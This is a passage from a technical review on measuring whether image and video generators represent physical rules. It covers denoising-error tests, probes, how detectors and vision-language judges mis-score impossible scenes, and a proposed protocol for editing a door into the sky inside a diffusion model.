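The average error L is related to the probability the model assigns to the clip, with a lower error standing for a higher probability. The model fails on a pair if

L(possible clip) ≥ L(impossible clip)

For instance, errors of 0.210 for the possible clip and 0.214 for the impossible one would count as a success. Random guessing would fail on half of the pairs. Averaged across 12 types of scene, the failure rates of 12 open models ranged from 60.8% for AnimateDiff to 43.6% for Hunyuan T2V, so even the best model did only slightly better than chance.

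The averages combine very different results. CogVideoX-2B failed on only 18.3% of pairs in which a shadow moves around an object, but on 83.3% of those in which something hits a pyramid of objects. The second rate is far worse than guessing, so something made the impossible clips consistently easier to denoise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the impossible events may be visually simpler. For example, a pyramid that doesn't scatter would leave less movement to predict. The low error for shadows may have a similar explanation, although the two types of shadow scene formed the easiest category overall. The impossible clips also mostly contain large errors, such as missing or reversed shadows, so they don't test exact lengths.

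The ranking of the models by failure rate agreed moderately with people's ratings of the models' own videos (a rank correlation of 0.44). The failure rates were almost unrelated to how attractive the videos looked.

A poor result doesn't prove the model lacks the relevant information, because the denoising error measures every detail of the clip, while a physical violation may affect only a small part. *GEOPHYS* (2026) reports that a linear probe on features from DINOv3, an image-analysis network, picked the possible clip in 62.4% of the same pairs, even for types of scene left out of its training. So the clips contain usable clues that the denoising error mostly doesn't reflect.

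In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran video models backwards from finished clips to noise and trained linear probes on the activations during this process. On two other sets of possible and impossible clips, probes on a small Wan model were right about 81% of the time. Probes on the compressed video that the model receives as input were right 50% of the time, so the information must arise inside the network. In the denoising test, a Wan model of the same size failed on 48.0% of pairs. The two tests used different clips, and the probes learned from labelled examples, but the gap suggests that a model can represent the difference between possible and impossible events even when its denoising error doesn't reflect it.

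In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found a similar signal in the middle layers of video models. Using the signal's gradient to steer CogVideoX-5B during generation substantially improved the physical consistency of its videos.

### What a failed picture can mean

If a model draws an ordinary scene instead of the impossible one, it may have misread the text, for example by taking a "full" glass to mean one filled to the level a restaurant would pour. The clock study suggests that misreading is not the whole explanation, because in six pictures from a pilot run the models printed the requested time in digits on the dial but left the hands at 10:10.

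The model may also be unable to represent the scene at all. The drawn dials help test this. MAI Image 2.5 got no picture fully right from text but got all nine right with the drawing, so it can draw hands in those positions but has trouble turning the words into angles. Krea 2 got none right even with the drawing, so its failure could have either cause. The test isn't perfect, because some models also copied the drawing's plain style, which may make a dial easier to draw.

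A third possibility is that the combination is rare and the model falls back on a common one. Lei and colleagues tested this by giving ten open models 113 unusual pairs of things alongside common pairs. Scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for the common pairs and from 0.80 to 0.90 for the rare ones. Replacing the names of objects with descriptions raised the scores for altered rules by 0.01 to 0.09, which suggests that familiar names lead the models to produce familiar pictures.

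But rarity doesn't explain most of the failures. Lei and colleagues also tested rules with simple symbols, so that the models had little to draw. The models scored only 0.19 to 0.61 under the ordinary rules, and half of them lost 0.04 or less when the rules changed. FLUX.2-dev, for example, fell from 0.53 to 0.52. If a model can't apply ordinary gravity to a few symbols, its failure at reversed gravity isn't caused by having learned the ordinary rule too well.

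Failures in one set of results can have several causes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to make counterfactual pictures and rejected many of them. It warns that the rejection counts include ambiguous and poor-quality pictures as well as pictures that showed the familiar version instead.

### What a successful picture can mean

A model may succeed only because its training data now includes pictures of the requested scene. People have shared the wine-glass problem widely, and newer models may have trained on the pictures of full glasses that followed. Developers can also fix a known failure directly. Cazzaniga cites a 2025 blog post about fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to draw full wine glasses. An outsider can't rule out either explanation without access to the training data, so a new test is more informative than a famous one.

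A language model may also have done the difficult part of the task. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of a language model's help by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 generated the images.

| Type of prompt | Strict score, original prompt | Strict score, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts common knowledge | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Needs a hidden calculation | 6.5 | 55.8 |
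| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 |

Both columns used the same image model, so any gain came from the wording. Rewriting helped most where a language model could work out the answer and put it in the prompt, for example by choosing values for 23 dice that add up to 131. It didn't help with spatial tasks, because the image model still has to get the geometry right. Commercial systems may rewrite prompts without showing the user, so a correct shadow could come from an added sentence describing where the shadow goes.

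GPT-6 Astra, a language model, drew the scenes by writing programs and scored 38.4 on the counterfactual prompts, higher than any of the image models.

### What prompts and internal edits can each decide

Reading and editing a model's activations can show at which stage a prompted scene goes wrong. For the clock, an experimenter could train a probe to read the hands' angles from the activations. If the probe reads 2:35 early in generation and 10:10 later, the model represented the requested time and then lost it. If it reads 10:10 from the start, the request probably never reached the part of the network that places the hands. The finished picture looks the same in both cases, so prompting alone can't distinguish them. In the second case, writing the angles for 2:35 into the activations would test whether the rest of the network can draw them.

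An edit inside the model can also change one variable without naming it in the prompt. A prompt for a lower sun may bring in a sunset, a different landscape and the long shadows that usually go with them in photographs. Lowering the sun inside the model, while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed, is a much cleaner test of whether the shadow depends on the sun's height.

Prompts are better for testing what a complete system can do. They also leave the network to compute its own activations, so a failed scene can't be the result of a clumsy edit.

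An experimenter could combine the two methods to repeat the door experiment in a diffusion model, first asking for a door in the sky. If the model draws one, its later layers can render it, so a failed internal edit would suggest that the edit used the wrong strength, timing or features, or lacked support from the surroundings. The experimenter could then copy the door's activations from the successful picture into a run with a prompt for a house under a clear sky. If the copied activations produce a door on the wall of the house but not in the sky, the surroundings must be making the difference.

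## Scoring a rule-breaking picture, and what can mislead the score

An experimenter who repeats the door experiment in a diffusion model needs a reliable way to score the results. If a scoring program finds no door in the sky, the edit may have faded inside the network, the whole picture may have fallen apart, or the program may have missed a door that any person would notice. Four separate measurements help tell these cases apart: whether the edit took hold inside the network, whether the finished picture breaks the rule, whether the unedited parts changed to fit, and whether the picture is still coherent.

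| Outcome | Edit inside the network | Rule broken | Unedited parts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Registers, then fades or has no effect | No | Unchanged | Good |
| Adaptation | Persists | Partly or not at all | May change to fit | Good |
| Literal rendering | Persists | Yes | Mostly unchanged | Good |
| Collapse | Persists | Unclear | Change without a pattern | Poor |

Only the first measurement can tell suppression from an edit that never registered.

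### Object detectors and segmenters

Bau and colleagues counted doors with a segmentation network trained on photographs. An appendix to *GAN Dissection* shows how such a network can fail. When an older generator drew distorted bedrooms, the segmentation network labelled parts of them as sky, ground and building. To check how realistic each unit's pictures were, they took the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. They removed the false labels by leaving out units with an FID of 55 or more.

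A realism filter doesn't suit a test of broken rules. Even a perfectly drawn door in the sky makes a picture less like a photograph, so the filter could discard the pictures the experiment is meant to find. Chen and colleagues also removed about 10% of their pictures as visibly corrupted, because the depth estimator could not label them reliably. That was reasonable because they did it before making any edits. Removing corrupted pictures after an edit would hide the collapses and perhaps some literal renderings.

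Detectors can also miss objects that are plainly visible. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, while false alarms fell by a third or more. A detector is therefore much more likely to overlook a real door in the sky than to report an imaginary one, and its mistakes will look like suppression. Lowering the confidence threshold would not help much, because the detectors mostly failed to propose the object at all. Detection got worse on very typical backgrounds as well as very unusual ones, so an experimenter should also check the detector on doors in walls.

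Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared photographs in which an object appears with its usual companions and with unusual ones. Five families of recognition model, including multimodal language models, scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the unusual combinations. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it. To measure how typical a pair of objects is, they use normalised pointwise mutual information:

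NPMI = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of pictures that contain both objects. The score is −1 for pairs that never appear together, 0 for pairs that appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 for pairs that always appear together. It can mislead when used to rate implausible edits because it ignores position. If 60% of photographs contain sky, 40% contain a door and 30% contain both, the score is log(0.30 / 0.24) / −log 0.30 ≈ 0.19. Doors and sky would count as a typical pair, although the door is almost never *in* the sky.

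Location can matter more than the object itself. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that detectors consistently overlooked objects in certain regions of a street scene. The best check is therefore to paste ordinary pictures of doors into the exact places the experiment will edit, and count how many the detector finds. The experimenter can then correct the results:

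true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the detector finds 61% of the pasted doors and reports a door in 1% of untouched skies. If it reports doors in 13% of the edited pictures, the share that actually contain a door is about (0.13 − 0.01) / (0.61 − 0.01) = 20%. The correction assumes that generated doors are as easy to detect as pasted ones, which people can check on a sample.

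### Depth estimators and geometric checks

Depth estimators also rely on what scenes usually look like. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art and other flat surfaces painted to look three-dimensional. Six leading estimators, including the MiDaS model that Chen and colleagues used, all predicted relief that wasn't there. In one example, an estimator correctly predicted that a painted road was flat when given the whole scene, but predicted obstacles on the same stretch when given only a crop. Running an estimator on both the full picture and a crop is an easy way to find unstable predictions.

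Some estimators infer distance mainly from an object's vertical position in the picture. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) resized objects while keeping the point where they touched the ground, and the estimated distance did not change. This helps in a perspective test with cars, because a car of the wrong size would not distort the distance estimate. But a floating door does not touch the ground, and such an estimator would probably place it far away because it is high in the picture.

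Chen and colleagues used MiDaS both to train their probes and to score the edited pictures, so the score would not reveal an error that MiDaS made both times. It would be better to score the pictures with a different depth estimator.

Geometric checks depend less on familiar appearances. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise generated pictures from the outlines of objects and shadows, line segments, and maps of the apparent camera angle, without colours or textures. But another network has to find the shadows first, and it could miss a strange one. *Shedding Light* (2026) measures the direction of the light by asking an image-editing model to add a matte grey sphere to a scene, then fitting a computer-rendered sphere to the result. After an edit that moves a lamp, the sphere would measure the light without relying on the shadow under test. Trying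 the method first on photographs with known lighting would show whether the editing model tends to light spheres from one side.

### Human ratings

People easily notice a door in the sky but can miss large errors in shadows and reflections. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, discusses a well-known example with faces. A face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is also upside down. A picture rated "natural" may therefore still break the rule. It is better to ask where the shadow points or what the door is attached to than whether the picture looks right.

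Where naturalness does matter, Fukiage compares matched pairs:

loss of naturalness = rating of the original − rating of the altered version

This keeps a scene that people would rate poorly anyway from counting against the edit.

Fukiage also tested whether a generator's own denoising error could substitute for human ratings. Across 25 generators, the change in error between the two versions of a picture correlated with the change in ratings, with correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for lighting. This worked with alterations that only rearranged what was already in the picture, but removing a shadow could lower the error even though the scene became less natural. A door in a smooth sky adds edges and detail, so it would probably raise the error whether or not the model had learned a rule about doors.

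### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can score thousands of pictures cheaply, but they often report what is usual instead of what the picture shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures. The second picture in each pair has an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the wrong answers, the model gave the usual number.

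The models gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed (about two thirds of pictures) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). A judge may therefore overlook a door missing from a house more often than a door added to the sky. Warning the models that pictures might be altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted.

The score also depends on the exact question. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models were right only 2.12% of the time when they counted the legs of birds and mammals with an extra leg. But the models in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) were right more than 80% of the time when asked the colour of "this" object, even if the colour was wrong for it. Good results on one kind of altered picture are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

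Such judges can do better when they compare two pictures than when they assess one. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs in which an object and its shadow had been mirrored together, so that the shadow no longer fitted the light in the scene. When asked whether a shadow was physically consistent, the models scored close to 50%. The test then showed the correct and mirrored versions side by side, with each pair in both orders so that always choosing the same side would score 50%. The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, scored 63.0%, compared with 90.9% for people.

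Yet the same model correctly identified whether a visible shadow pointed left or right 92.4% of the time. So it is safer to ask a judge for simple facts, such as the directions of the shadow and the light, and have a program apply the rule. *Physics-Based Benchmarking Metrics for Multimodal Synthetic Images* (2025) similarly combines fixed rules with a language model's score, and its verdicts matched the majority of three people on 200 of 210 pictures.

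The judge should also get the picture without being told what the experimenter expects. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 judges rejected wrong answers 42.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of the time when an ordinary justification was added. Overall quality scores can't replace specific questions. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that language models matched people fairly well on overall ratings but were far worse than people at detecting wrong anatomy.

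### Finding errors without a list

A detector or a questionnaire can only find errors that someone has thought of. *How does My Model Fail?* (Tang, Sinha and Liu, November 2025) introduced Matryoshka transcoders, which search for types of physical error automatically in four stages.

1. Two people labelled 3,410 generated pictures, of which 888 were plausible and 2,522 contained errors. The researchers added 5,000 photographs as further plausible examples.
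2. They trained a small classifier to separate the two groups. It takes 768 numbers from CLIP's image network, turns them into 256, and then into a single score.
3. They trained the transcoder to predict the 256 numbers from the 768 by way of up to 2,048 sparse features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder rebuilds what the next layer computes from that input.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined the 20 pictures that most activated each feature and described what they had in common, including any shared error.

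The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. If h is the classifier's 256 numbers and ĥₘ is the prediction from only the first m features, training minimises

loss = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², for m = 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048

The first 128 features have to make a reasonable prediction alone, which encourages them to represent broad patterns and leaves the finer ones to later features.

A feature counts as an error feature if at least 95% of the pictures that activate it contain errors. About 16% of the features met this threshold, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Tang and colleagues then compared eight image models by the average number of error features active in each picture.

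| Model | Error features per picture |
|---|---|
| FLUX | 38.0 |
| Kolors | 40.8 |
| Stable-Cascade | 43.1 |
| SDXL-large | 46.8 |
| SDXL-medium | 48.7 |
| "DALL-E3" | 49.8 |
| SDXL-base | 53.1 |
| SDXL-turbo | 74.2 |

The reference for "DALL-E3" leads to a user's model on the Hugging Face website, not to OpenAI's system. Tang and colleagues say that sample pictures show the ranking agrees with human perception, but they give no figure for the agreement.

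The features may partly reflect how pictures look rather than whether they are physically possible. Every photograph in the training data counted as plausible, while 74% of the generated pictures contained errors. A feature that responded to any generated-looking picture would therefore have an error share of about 74% among the generated pictures. The paper reports a large cluster of features between 70% and 80%. The 95% threshold excludes that cluster, but one of the paper's three example features responds to hand-drawn and painted styles, which break no physical law.

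For the door experiment, a jump in the number of error features after an edit could help flag collapse. The method is less suitable for finding a well-drawn door in the sky because it may miss rare violations, as Tang and colleagues warn.

### When the edit itself misleads

Even a perfect score can lead to a wrong conclusion if the edit puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a layer has two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first activation from the natural point (r, 0) and the second from the natural point (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. The paper also reports measurements of shifts away from the natural distribution caused by three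 common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

Such a shift is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that plays no part in ordinary pictures. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) stresses that activating such a pathway can also make an edit succeed, so a door that appears as planned does not prove that the model normally draws doors that way.

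The most useful control is an edit of equal size that breaks no rule, such as adding the same door features to a wall. It shows whether the edit itself causes the failure, but it can't remove that problem completely, because door activations surrounded by sky are unusual by design.

Random edits of equal size show how much effect any disturbance would have. In *GAN Dissection*, switching off 20 units linked to visible defects improved the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. But random edits can have too little effect for a fair comparison. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of language models, searched 5,000 random sets of attention heads for the 16 sets that best matched the real one on several measures, including the damage they caused. An experimenter could likewise include random edits that change the picture as much as the door edit does.

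Random edits also help detect the unused probe directions that Emneby and colleagues described. If an edit along the probe's direction produces no more doors on walls than random edits do, there is no evidence that the model uses that direction to draw doors. Researchers should use a separate probe to check whether the edit took effect, because adjusting activations until one probe gives the target reading guarantees that probe's result.

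The strength of an edit needs a sweep, since a weak edit looks like suppression and a strong one causes collapse. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) sets strength relative to the average length of the activation vectors:

strength = r × average activation length

With an average length of 50, r = 0.4 gives a strength of 20. Scaling the strength this way makes edits at different layers easier to compare. Trying many strengths in the sky and reporting only the best would exaggerate success, so the experimenter should choose the main strength on separate pictures, as *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does with FLUX.1.

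Later layers can also undo an edit. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) changed an internal estimate of time at layer 6 of text diffusion models. By the final blocks, probes gave nearly the same readings as in an unedited run, except after extreme edits. Making the edit at different layers in separate runs shows where this happens. If a door edit disappears when made early but works when made later, the layers in between are probably cancelling it.

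However, later layers can weaken a signal without reacting to the edit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that in language models, some apparent self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the signal before anyone intervened. Suppose later layers reduce a door signal from 10 to 6 on the wall. If they also reduce it from 10 to 6 in the sky, they aren't responding to the location, but a drop from 10 to 1 in the sky would mean the location matters.

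Finally, each edit needs many seeds. If no door appears with 20 seeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. If no door appears with 200 seeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1.5%.

### A protocol for a door in the sky

The proposed protocol below combines these controls, but nobody has run it. It uses the original SDXL with 25 steps because the sparse autoencoder features of Surkov and colleagues work in that setting and the layout has time to form.

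1. **Scenes.** Generate 300 pictures of a brick house under a clear sky and 300 of a plain grey backdrop. Mark boxes of equal size on an empty part of the wall, in the sky and on the backdrop. Set aside 100 seeds for calibration.
2. **Edits.** Collect door features from doors in many settings, including free-standing doors and any doors in the sky that the model draws when prompted. This avoids choosing features only because they work on walls. Collect bird features in the same way.
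3. **Calibration.** For three layers and three periods of denoising, find the lowest strength at which doors appear on the wall in about 80% of attempts. Do the same for birds in the sky, which confirms that the sky can take an edit at all.
4. **Main test.** With the other 200 seeds, add each object in each of the three places at five strengths, from half to four times the calibrated one. This gives 2 × 3 × 200 × 5 × 9 = 54,000 pictures.
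5. **Random controls.** Repeat a sample of the edits with random directions, some equal in length to the door edit and others equal in their effect on the picture.
6. **Tracing.** Use separate probes to follow the door signal through later layers and steps, both on the wall and in the sky.
7. **Scoring.** Run a detector on every picture and correct its results with pasted doors and birds. For one layer and period chosen during calibration, have three people examine the 1,200 pictures made at the calibrated strength. They should not know which edit produced each picture. Ask them what is in the box, what surrounds it, what else looks unusual, and whether the picture is coherent.

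A door counts as in the sky only if sky still surrounds it, because an early edit may lead the model to draw a building there. The experimenter keeps every picture and reports collapses separately. The invented success rates below show how to read the results.

| Door on wall | Door on backdrop | Door in sky | Door in sky, double strength | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 5% | 5% | The sky prevents the door from appearing |
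| 80% | 75% | 5% | 60% | The sky opposes the door, but a stronger edit overcomes it |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | The door features need a wall around them |
| 80% | 75% | 70% | 75% | Nothing after the edited layer keeps doors out of the sky |

The GAN experiment left open whether doors fail to appear in the sky because there is no wall to support them or because the sky suppresses them. The grey backdrop separates these explanations because it has neither wall nor sky. If doors appear on the backdrop but not in the sky, a missing wall can't be the reason, and the tracing can show at which layer the door signal starts to fade.
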